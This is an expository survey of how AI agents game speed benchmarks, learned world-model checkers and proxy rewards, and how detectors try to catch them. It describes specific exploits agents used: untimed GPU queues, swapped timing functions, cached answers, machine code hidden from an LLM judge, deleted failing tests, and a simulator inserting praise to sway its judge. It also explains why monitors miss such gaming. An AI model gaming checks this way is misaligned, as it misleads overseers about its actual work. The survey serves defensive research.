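If the hardware limit is 1 ms and an existing solution takes 6 ms, a kernel scores 0.5 for matching the existing solution, 0.94 for taking 1.3 ms and 1 for reaching the limit. A time of 0.4 ms, which is impossible if the limit is correct, would score 1.14, above the maximum of 1. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit, since either could be wrong.

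Other checks catch most cheats. Lin and colleagues developed them after seeing what their own agents tried on the problems. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, and some agents put the real computation in a queue that the timer did not cover. Some kernels computed the answer during the correctness check and returned a stored copy during timing. Others replaced the timing function with one that reported lower numbers.

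The dynamic checks target these tricks while a kernel runs. The test software counts active threads, waits for hidden work to finish and checks that the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses. It gives each timed run fresh copies of the inputs at new addresses, so a kernel cannot use an address to look up an old answer. It also repeats the correctness check with different random inputs and clears the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

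In the static check, an LLM judge reads the code before the kernel runs, looking for exploits that are too varied or too well disguised for fixed rules to catch. Some submissions contained compiled machine code stored as text, which bypasses this kind of review because the judge has no readable source.

Together the checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Type of cheating | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
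|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task specified | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a queue outside the timer | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other, such as skipping the work after one correct answer | 29 | 0.7% |

The largest category, substituting less precise numbers, is also the most debatable. GPUs process these numbers faster, and many AI models work just as well with them. Lin and colleagues allow the substitution under strict conditions, while Hari and colleagues allow it in general, so the same kernel could count as cheating in one study and good engineering in the other. Lin and colleagues give no false alarm rate or miss rate for their checks, but they acknowledge that their ban on multiple queues also rules out kernels that would use them legitimately.

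Without such checks, an exploit can spread through a whole training run. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that learned to write kernels by reinforcement learning, with speed as the reward. Of the model's 250 kernels, 82 (32.8%) ran work in a queue that the timer did not measure, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. Changing the prompt was not enough to fix this. Users on GitHub then found another exploit, in which the kernel returned a result it had not yet calculated.

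### Giving the limit to a reviewer

Hari and colleagues used the hardware limit both to flag suspicious runtimes and to inform an LLM judge. They ran agents based on three OpenAI models on the 59 KernelBench problems, with 40 attempts at each problem. Their runtime check flagged any kernel whose time was more than 10% below the limit. Their judge read each kernel alongside a report of the operations and data that an honest solution should need. The report is meant to help the judge catch exploits that nobody listed in advance. For example, a judge told to expect a large matrix multiplication can notice that the code doesn't contain one. A third check searched the log of what ran on the GPU and flagged attempts that used only library routines.

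Most rejections came from the judge and the library check, while the runtime check rarely flagged anything. Together, the three removed between 7 and 314 attempts, depending on the model and set-up. In the worst case, leaving out the filters would have inflated the agents' average speedup over PyTorch by a factor of 1.9, from 2.85 to 5.34.

Hari and colleagues attribute most of that inflation to gaming, but this depends on the judge's labels, which could be wrong in either direction. In another setup, with the smaller model GPT-5-mini, allowing library-only solutions would have raised the average from 1.27 to 2.28. Those programs were valid and fast, but Hari and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to measure the agents' ability to write new kernels.

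The inflated average of 5.34 times the speed of PyTorch was physically possible, because kernels that reached the hardware limit on every problem would have averaged 7.46 times. An agent whose honest kernels averaged 2.85 times PyTorch's speed could have made them appear 2.6 times faster than they were, on average, before reaching the limit.

The judge's labels also show that once an agent had found an exploit, its later attempts at the same problem tended to reuse it. Instructions not to cheat had mixed effects. In one set-up with GPT-5-mini, they cut the number of library-only attempts from 345 to 51, but the number of attempts that the judge labelled as gaming rose from 50 to 95.

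### Checking the code itself

Fixed rules can settle some questions about a program with less computation than an LLM judge. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) combined a judge with static reachability analysis when they trained GPT-5 to write kernels. Reachability analysis identifies which parts of a program can run from its starting point, so it can expose a kernel that the model wrote but the program never calls. The log check used by Hari and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it covers what actually ran, not just what could have run. Neither method can establish that a kernel does the right calculation.

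Tehrani and colleagues also limited how much a model could gain from a false speed. An incorrect kernel earns nothing, and a correct one earns

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-0.8)}}$$

where $s$ is its speedup over a version that PyTorch's compiler has optimised. A kernel that matches the compiler earns 0.55, a 5-fold speedup earns 0.985, and no speedup can earn more than 1. The model therefore has almost no incentive to turn a false 5-fold speedup into a false 1,000-fold one. This should make training more stable, but it also means that an exploit can earn nearly the full reward at a speed the hardware might allow.

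LLM judges can catch some of these plausible cheats. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judge 453 kernels that had passed the team's extra tests and still beat PyTorch. Claude flagged 14 kernels and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, with only 6 flagged by both. After a manual review, Zhang and colleagues classed 4 of those 6 as cheating. The other 2 had built the task's array sizes into the code, which is a standard way to make a kernel faster.

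Requiring both judges to agree reduced false alarms, but it probably also let faulty kernels through. The 8 kernels that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra, with errors too small for the tests to detect. Zhang and colleagues did not count them as cheating. Most of the 34 flags raised only by GPT-5.5 concerned unusual inputs, such as invalid numbers. The audit gives no miss rate because it did not independently check the 405 kernels that neither judge flagged.

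The 4 confirmed cases show how hard it is to distinguish a cheat from a mistake. One kernel was supposed to compute running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. It stopped when the product became too small for the computer to represent, which always happened early with the test's numbers. This looks like a deliberate shortcut. Another kernel paired numbers with the wrong targets, but its output was an average over about a billion random entries, so the error almost disappeared. This could easily have been a programming mistake. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompts, the models wrote correct kernels for all 4 problems. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had exploited their knowledge of the tests, but a fresh attempt might also have corrected a mistake.

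### When the limit is wrong

The speed-of-light limit depends on a count of the necessary work and a description of the hardware. If the calculated minimum time is too short, a kernel can skip work and still pass, and if it is too long, the check will flag honest kernels.

It is easy to mishandle cache when calculating the limit. Suppose the 3 GB in the earlier example is really a 10 MB table that the kernel reads 300 times. After the first read, the table can stay in the cache, which supplies data faster than main memory. The kernel might then actually finish in 0.4 ms, and a limit that ignored the cache would wrongly rule that time out.

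Hari and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each piece of input is fetched from main memory only once. The assumption protects honest kernels but can make the limit too loose. When the data does not fit in the cache, a real kernel has to fetch some of it again. An agent could skip work that takes as long as those repeated fetches and still stay within the limit. SOLAR can narrow this gap by accounting for the size of the fast memory.

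Whoever designs the check must also choose which arithmetic rate to assume. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices up to eight times faster if they use slightly less precise numbers. For the matrices in the earlier example, that would reduce the limit from 18 ms to 2.3 ms. A kernel that used the faster method and did all the work in 3 ms would be wrongly flagged under the 18 ms limit. But the 2.3 ms limit would miss a kernel that used the slower method and finished in about 3 ms by skipping five-sixths of the work. Hari and colleagues assumed fast, low-precision arithmetic for their runtime check to avoid flagging legitimate kernels.

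It can also be unclear how much work is necessary. SOLAR uses the sizes of the arrays but not their values, so it cannot detect when the values make part of a calculation redundant. One KernelBench problem multiplies large matrices and later subtracts a quantity from itself, so the answer is always zero. A kernel that just writes zeros is correct for every input, but it skips the work included in the limit. Hari and colleagues accept that this could count as a valid optimisation, but they left the problem out of their study.

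The token-picking kernel of Luo and colleagues is a clearer case of honest skipping, because a program that needs every token has no reason to score them. A minimum runtime that included the scoring would be too high in principle, but this might not matter for short sequences. In one of their typical cases, the scoring would involve at most about 4 MB of data, which a B200 can move in half a microsecond. The kernel took about 4 microseconds, much of it fixed startup time, so it would have passed anyway.

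## Learned world models as checkers, and how their errors hide gaming

The tank's level can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and a GPU's speed limit from its specifications. No comparable formula predicts what a car's camera will show after the wheel turns, or what a computer will print when an agent runs an unfamiliar script. Researchers can instead record many actions and their results, and train a neural network, called a world model, to predict the result of the next action. A detector can then use the world model as its checking model and flag any report that is too far from the prediction.

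Most research on world models is about other uses, mainly helping robots plan and giving agents a simulated place to practise. Its evidence about the models' errors therefore only partly applies to detecting false reports.

### From recordings to a surprise score

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, work mainly with DreamerV3, a widely used world model. At each step, DreamerV3 holds a summary $h_t$ of past observations and actions. One part of the network uses only this summary to predict the current state $z_t$, a compressed description of the situation. (This $z_t$ is unrelated to the tank's test score $z$.) The prediction is a probability distribution, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. When a new observation $x_t$ arrives, such as a camera image, another part of the network combines it with $h_t$ to make a better-informed estimate, $q(z_t \mid h_t,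 x_t)$.

Training adjusts the network on recorded sequences so that the prediction comes closer to the better-informed estimate. The network could achieve this trivially by describing every situation in the same way, so training also requires it to reconstruct the observation from $z_t$ and $h_t$. Once training is over, the remaining gap between the two distributions is the surprise score:

$$\text{surprise}_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big] = \sum_{z} q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

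Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the state recorded only whether a gate is open, and the camera image makes the network 99% sure that it is. The surprise is 0.64 if the network had predicted a 50% chance of an open gate, and 4.5 if it had predicted a 1% chance.

For the tank, an engineer could look up the alarm threshold in a chi-squared table. A trained network's surprise scores follow no such known distribution, so engineers usually run the network on honest recordings held out of its training and set the threshold at the score that, say, 1% of them exceed. They have to know that those recordings are honest and resemble the ones the detector will later check.

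Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the surprise score in two simulators, one for city driving and one for robot navigation. When they corrupted the sensors with glare, blockages, delays and other faults, surprise rose with the intensity of the noise. Their system uses the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise and ignores the others. They report that agents with several sensors maintained their performance better with this method than with the alternatives. For an agent with a single sensor, the system instead measures the error in reconstructing the image. If this error passes a threshold, the agent ignores the image and acts on the network's own prediction.

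Glare and static are easier to catch than gaming, because they don't resemble a plausible report. In the tests with several sensors, at least one always worked. A system that selects sensors that agree with its predictions will also discard an accurate sensor when those predictions are wrong. The operator at Texas City made a similar mistake when he trusted a level reading that fell as he expected.

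### What a residual contains

Let $x$ be the true outcome, $a$ the amount by which somebody has falsified the report, $n$ the random noise in the measurement and $\hat{x}$ the prediction. The report is $y = x + a + n$, so the residual is

$$y - \hat{x} \;=\; \underbrace{a}_{\text{falsification}} \;+\; \underbrace{(x-\hat{x})}_{\text{model error}} \;+\; \underbrace{n}_{\text{noise}}$$

The detector has only the total residual. A residual of 5 cm at the tank could come from a 5 cm falsification and a perfect model, an honest reading and a model that predicts 5 cm too low, or an 11 cm falsification and a model that predicts 6 cm too high. For images and text, the three parts don't simply add together, but each still affects the surprise score.

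Averaging many readings reduces noise but often doesn't reduce model error, because a network tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation. An engineer with a long record can therefore establish that something is wrong without knowing whether it is the report or the model.

### Four ways for gaming to hide

Engineers have to widen the tolerance to allow for model error, as with the tank's worn flow meters. A learned model's accuracy also varies between situations, so a single tolerance may have to be wide enough for the situation the model predicts worst. Suppose the residuals of honest readings have a standard deviation of 2 cm in steady running and 8 cm during startups, which take up a tenth of the time. Keeping false alarms at 1% overall then requires a limit of 13.2 cm. In steady running, a reading raised by 10 cm now passes about 94% of the time, whereas the original limit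 of 5.15 cm would almost always catch it. Separate limits would solve this for steady running, but the startup limit would have to be 20.6 cm, and an agent that could choose when to falsify a reading would do it during a startup.

An error in a consistent direction can cancel a falsehood. Suppose a model of the tank always predicts 6 cm too high, while the test still assumes a spread of 2 cm and raises an alarm when $z$ (the squared residual divided by its variance) exceeds 6.63. Leaving out noise, the results are:

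| Reading | Accurate model | Model that predicts 6 cm too high |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | $z = 0$, passes | $z = 9$, alarm |
| Raised by 6 cm | $z = 9$, alarm | $z = 0$, passes |
| Raised by 11 cm | $z = 30.25$, alarm | $z = 6.25$, passes |

With noise, the biased model flags about two-thirds of honest readings but only 1% of readings inflated by 6 cm. If passing this check is part of an agent's reward, training will push the agent towards reporting the false reading, even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

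Operators who face that many alarms would probably retrain the model on recent readings. This works if the readings are genuine. If somebody has raised all of them by 6 cm, the retrained model will predict 6 cm too high, and the false readings will look normal. If only half the readings are false, a model that minimises its average squared error will predict 3 cm too high. Genuine and falsified readings will then both give $z = 2.25$ and pass.

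Such contamination is a practical risk because developers train world models on recorded runs of AI agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, presents a world model trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions, many of them from agents. The filters it describes remove broken or uninformative steps, such as failed page loads and repeated retries, so a gamed run without such steps would probably stay in the training data.

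Clean data would not fully solve the problem, because gaming can produce genuine observations. When an agent deletes the failing checks from a test file, the computer really does report that all tests pass. An accurate world model would predict exactly that output. The surprise score would therefore miss the deletion, since it measures whether an outcome was predictable and not whether the program's owner wanted it.

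Search makes each of these weaknesses more serious. If a detector misses 2% of gamed attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

This assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance of escaping, independently of the others. Attempts at one task usually resemble each other, so the real figure could be much lower. For example, if the detector always catches a particular exploit, a hundred copies of it will all fail. But an agent that varies its attempts needs the detector to miss only once, because it can then repeat the exploit that earned a reward. Hari and colleagues saw this reuse among agents that wrote GPU kernels.

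Selection also favours errors when nobody falsifies anything. If an agent picks the plan with the best predicted outcome from 100 that are equally good in reality, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chosen prediction will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the same tendency for optimisation to favour actions with over-optimistic predictions. A model's average error can therefore be small on ordinary behaviour but large on the behaviour an optimised agent settles on.

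### A proof that imperfect models are exploitable

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that almost any error in a world model creates an opening of this kind. They describe an agent by its policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition model $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state after each action. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

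$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the real environment and $\mathcal{T}'$ the learned model. The pair is exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

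$\pi'$ is better than $\pi$ according to the model, but worse in reality. Even if the reward function is exactly what the designer wants, an agent that optimises inside the model can end up with the worse policy, because the model is wrong about what the agent's actions lead to.

The main theorem, applied to world models, states that every pair of transition models is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless one model gives all the policies the same value or both models rank them in the same order. An open subset contains a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, along with all policies that differ only slightly from it. A model can therefore be inaccurate but harmless. In one example, the learned model replaces 30% of each true prediction with pure chance but still ranks a whole family of policies correctly.

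The proof compares gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy raises its value fastest. If the gradients under the two models point in different directions at some policy, then some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that change form an exploiting pair. If the gradients instead point the same way throughout the open subset, the two models must rank all policies alike, which is one of the exceptions. This follows because values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions agreement in a small region extends to all policies.

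The theorem still applies if we consider only sensible policies, such as all those whose true value is within any fixed margin of the best, or all nearly deterministic ones. Considering only a finite list of policies may avoid the problem, but isn't guaranteed to. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues showed earlier that, under mild conditions, a finite list always allows a proxy that differs from the true reward without reversing any comparison between policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show by counterexample that the same conditions don't guarantee a world model with this property. Their counterexample is harmless, though, because every possible model ranks its three policies correctly.

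They also measure how bad a reversal can be. A pair of models is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if both inequalities hold by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter, is at most

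$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

When $\varepsilon = 1$, the reward for one perfect step, the safe horizon is 11 steps if the model's probabilities are never off by more than 1 percentage point. It is 101 steps if they are never off by more than 0.01 percentage points. The model has to become a hundred times more accurate for the agent to plan about nine times further ahead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the bound is tight by constructing a pair of two-state models that reaches it.

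The formula has limited practical use because $\delta$ is a worst case. A network that predicts almost everything perfectly but is completely wrong about one rare state has $\delta = 1$ and a safe horizon of 2 steps. Measuring $\delta$ would also require the true probabilities for every state and action, and a learned model would be unnecessary if those were known.

The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. It shows that reversals exist, but not that training will find one or that the loss will be large. Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that small, rare reversals matter much for safety. The most useful consequence for a detector is that a low prediction error doesn't show that the model ranks an honest agent above one that exploits it.

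### Correcting for error during operation

If engineers can't remove a world model's errors in advance, they can try to measure them as they arise. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) does this for a robot's safety filter, a program that takes over when the robot's next action looks dangerous. The filter relies on a safety value $V(z)$, which is learned inside the world model and is low for states that tend to lead to failure. If the world model underestimates the risk of failure, the safety value is too high and the filter reacts too late.

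At each step, the method takes the distance between the state the model predicted, $\hat{z}_t$, and the state inferred from the actual observation, $z_t$:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert_2$$

The filter uses the errors so far to choose a radius around the next prediction, with a cap calibrated on earlier runs. It then finds the state within that radius with the lowest safety value and uses that value in place of the original one. The radius and the correction are small when recent predictions have been accurate and grow as predictions get worse, so the filter allows for much worse outcomes and steps in earlier when predictions have been poor.

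The radius adapts through a simple rule. It is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors, where

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Each error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and each error inside raises it by 0.01. The two effects balance when one error in five falls outside.

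Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often errors exceed the capped radius. With their settings for a simulated robot arm, in at least 95% of runs of 1,000 steps, no more than about 32% of the errors would exceed it. This holds if the new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts making recovery moves. They acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

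An experiment with a simulated car shows the benefit of measuring a world model's error directly. The model was trained on 1,500 drives before a slippery zone was added, where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. One competing filter used an ensemble, a group of predictors whose disagreement measures uncertainty. In the slippery zone, the predictors agreed with one another but were all wrong, and the car crashed. Another filter checked whether the safety value was consistent with the model's own predictions. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the safety value contained the same error as the model. The directly measured error rose at once, and the filter that used it steered the car clear.

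Cao and Bansal then ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws, including some that had missed, and counted how many misses each filter prevented. All the filters prevented many misses in ordinary conditions, but when the model received observations about two-thirds of a second late, the best competing filter prevented half as many as theirs did. Each condition had only 20 failed throws, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The extra search roughly doubled the computing time, to 40 milliseconds a step, which was still fast enough for the arm.

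This success doesn't transfer directly to detecting false reports, because the method treats the observation as the truth and attributes any disagreement to the model. At the tank, if the gauge were raised by 6 cm, the method would conclude that the model was 6 cm too low. Similarly, the late observations increased the measured error even though the world model hadn't changed and only its inputs were out of date. This hardly matters for a robot, since caution is sensible whether the model or the observations are at fault, but someone deciding whether an agent falsified its report needs to know which was wrong.

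### A simulator that learned to report success

In one case the world model itself learned to game its score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web searches and phone screens. When an agent sends a command, the model predicts what a real computer would return. The final stage of training used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score from an LLM judge, which rated its predictions from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality.

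The simulator learned to insert assurances into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose without the simulation becoming more faithful. If a real computer would have returned an error, such an assurance is a false outcome report, and an agent that practised in the simulator might learn to rely on an action that doesn't work.

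The Qwen Team responded by making the judge harder to sway. For some of the data, a program marks the prediction right or wrong, and this mark has a weight of one tenth in the combined reward. The judge's instructions now require an exact match for the output of a calculation or the contents of a file, so praise inserted there earns nothing. Details that nobody could predict, such as process numbers and timestamps, only need to be plausible. The training software also passes only the tagged prediction to the judge, leaving out the reasoning, where the simulator might praise its own work.

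Another remedy is to do without the judge. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a simulator for predictions that are close in meaning to what the real environment returned, and reports that this was less open to reward hacking than using an LLM judge. Because its predictions are compared with real results, the simulator gains less from a confident tone, although similarity in meaning is still a proxy.

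The finished Qwen simulator scored 58.7 out of 100 on the team's own benchmark, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. No model scored above 38 on predicting web search results, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities. A detector that flagged every difference between a reported output and this simulator's prediction would wrongly flag many honest agents. The comparison could instead be limited to the parts of the output that a command fully determines, but for those parts, rerunning the command on a real machine is usually simpler and more reliable.

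Developers might also use a simulator to vet actions before an agent takes them. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) warn that the simulator's prediction errors can let harmful actions through, and argue that some of these errors are intrinsic to approximate simulation.

### Finding out where the model is wrong

Ensembles are popular because they need no new measurements, but they detect only errors on which their members differ. Suppose five models of the tank share an upward bias of 6 cm, and each also has its own error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Averaging the models reduces that standard deviation to 0.9 cm but does not reduce the shared bias. An uncertainty estimate based on their disagreement would be about 2 cm, a third of the bias. Models trained on the same data are likely to share such biases.

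Uncertainty estimates can also make a system too cautious. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm tests, the ensemble-based filter had the fewest failures when the model no longer matched the environment, but it classed so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. A detector of false reports need not stall, because it can pass unfamiliar cases to a person. It should not exempt them, since an agent could then escape the check by doing something unusual.

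Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trace false predictions to situations that the training data barely covers. They train predictors of where a world model will go wrong and use them to target data collection at those situations. Their method can adapt a trained model to a new environment with as few as 50 recorded runs from a real environment. This is encouraging for anyone maintaining a checking model, because collecting 50 runs takes modest work in many settings.

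They conclude that false predictions are inherently a problem of data coverage. The slippery car fits this only loosely. The training data contained no slippery zones, but the ensemble showed no sign of uncertainty there, apparently because the car's positions and headings were familiar. If the environment changes but looks the same, only new measurements will reveal the change. Gaming may also be common in the data, as with the tank readings that somebody had raised for months. More of the same data would then make the checker more confident but no more accurate.

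A few good measurements can expose a constant bias. If an operator measures the tank's level by hand four times, and the differences from the model's estimates have a standard deviation of 2 cm, the average difference is accurate to about 1 cm, so a bias of 6 cm would be obvious.

Errors confined to rare situations are harder to find, and the chance of finding them depends heavily on where the operator looks. Suppose the model is badly wrong in a situation that makes up 0.1% of ordinary operation, but an optimised agent spends 30% of its time there. A thousand random checks of ordinary operation have a 63% chance of including that situation at least once, while ten random checks of the agent's own runs have a 97% chance.

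The measurements have to come from something the agent cannot influence. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that when a world model evaluates another system, the value of the evaluation depends on its independence from that system, since an evaluator that shares data or components with the system can fail in the same way at the same time. The agent's runs are therefore useful for choosing which situations to check, but they are not good evidence of what happened in them. At the tank, an operator could take a dipstick reading when the reported level earns the agent the most reward.

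## Simulated traffic, epidemics and blood sugar: noticing when a rising score stops meaning success

When no reliable checking model is available, a detector can compare an agent's behavior with that of a trusted agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) turned this idea into a test with published data and measured how gaming changes as agents become more capable.

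Pan and colleagues used four simulators. In the first, the agent controls some of the cars on a highway. In the second, it sets the level of social distancing during a COVID epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it plays the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and then scored the agents on the true (intended) reward. Some proxies gave a goal too little weight, others replaced it with a different quantity, and one measured traffic only near a merge.

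### The car that would not merge

In one traffic task, cars on a ramp have to join a busy highway. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with average velocity. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly, while agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp.

Suppose 20 cars are driving along a 3 km stretch and one more wants to join:

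| | Car merges | Car stops on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 28 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the joining car | 20 m/s | 0 |
| Average velocity (the proxy) | 27.6 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Average commute | 109 s | 124 s after ten minutes, and rising |

Someone who saw only the average velocity would conclude that the larger network drove better.

Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, so a trend measured on smaller agents may give no warning of it. Finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward in the traffic task, and longer training in Riverraid raised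 the true reward at first and then lowered it.

Checking that the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together is not a sufficient safeguard, because gaming occurred even where they had a strong positive correlation. Among the cases tested, only the merging task with the velocity proxy had a negative correlation.

Some of the "true" rewards are also debatable. The diabetes proxy measures the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward is based on the patient's expected cost. An emergency visit is priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might prefer that treatment. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did badly only on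 political cost, which the proxy left out.

### Measuring the distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues then set a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not outstanding, and an unknown policy. Without seeing the true reward, it must decide whether the unknown policy is acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true rewards and excluded the ambiguous ones, leaving 74 policies from the traffic and COVID simulators, 38 of them problematic.

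The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals. At each pause they take the situation the unknown policy has reached and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ is their average, the two measures of distance are

$$\text{Jensen–Shannon} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M) \qquad \text{Hellinger} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int\left(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\right)^2$$

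where KL is the divergence used earlier for the surprise score. In the epidemic, the agent can raise, lower or maintain the level of restrictions. Suppose the trusted policy would maintain them with a probability of 80% and choose each of the other actions with 10%, while the unknown policy would raise them with 80%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then 0.31, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.33, out of a maximum of 1.

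Finally, the detector combines the distances from a whole run by taking either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). If the two policies differed in this way on 10 of 200 days and agreed on the rest, the mean Hellinger distance would be only 0.017, but the range would be 0.33.

Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

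| Task and flaw in the proxy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, a goal given the wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, traffic measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, velocity in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, a goal given the wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

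Each detector did poorly on at least one task, and an operator would not know in advance which one to use. The samples are also small. The first row covers 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, so reversing the order of one pair would change the score by almost 5 percentage points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's F1 score at the threshold that gives its best result. On the first task, all three detectors have a best F1 of 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

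A deeper problem is that a policy's distance from the trusted policy doesn't show whether it is better or worse. The trusted policy is only moderately good, so any policy that improves on it must act differently. A driver who merges more smoothly than the trusted one could be as far from it as a driver who refuses to merge.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) give evidence in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that this happens in practice. They examined a common defence that penalises the agent for departing from a safe policy. The agent maximises $J-\lambda D$, where $J$ is the observed reward, $D$ is the distance from the safe policy and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The distance is based on how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action in it. Suppose the safe policy has an observed reward of 10, a truly better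 policy has 20 at a distance of 2, and a policy that games the reward has 100 at a distance of 3. The better policy beats the safe one only if $\lambda$ is below 5, and beats the gaming one only if $\lambda$ is above 80, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the agent choose the better policy.

They looked for a workable weight in four small grid games, with ten training runs of each and four ways of making the comparison. In the game with rocks and diamonds described earlier, no weight worked in any run. A workable weight existed in at most 30% of runs in a game about watering tomatoes, and in at most 60% in a game about moving a box. In the fourth game, some of the comparisons yielded a workable weight in every run.

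### Testing the score instead of the agent

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes stress tests for the evaluator, which change something that should not matter and check whether the score changes. Suppose an LLM judge gives an essay 8 out of 10, but only 5 once someone deletes a sentence praising the essay. Three of the original points came from that sentence rather than from the essay's content.

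The tester has to know which details should not matter and change them without affecting any that should. A proxy that consistently measures the wrong quantity would also pass the test. On the highway, stopping the merging car really does raise the average velocity, so the average would stay just as high if the cars were repainted.

The paper's published accuracy figures are not, on their own, evidence that stress tests work. The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* and got its stress-test title in a January 2026 revision. The first version already contains the 78.4% precision and 18.3% miss rate that the Alan Turing Institute cites, but it reports them for a set of six detectors and describes no stress test.

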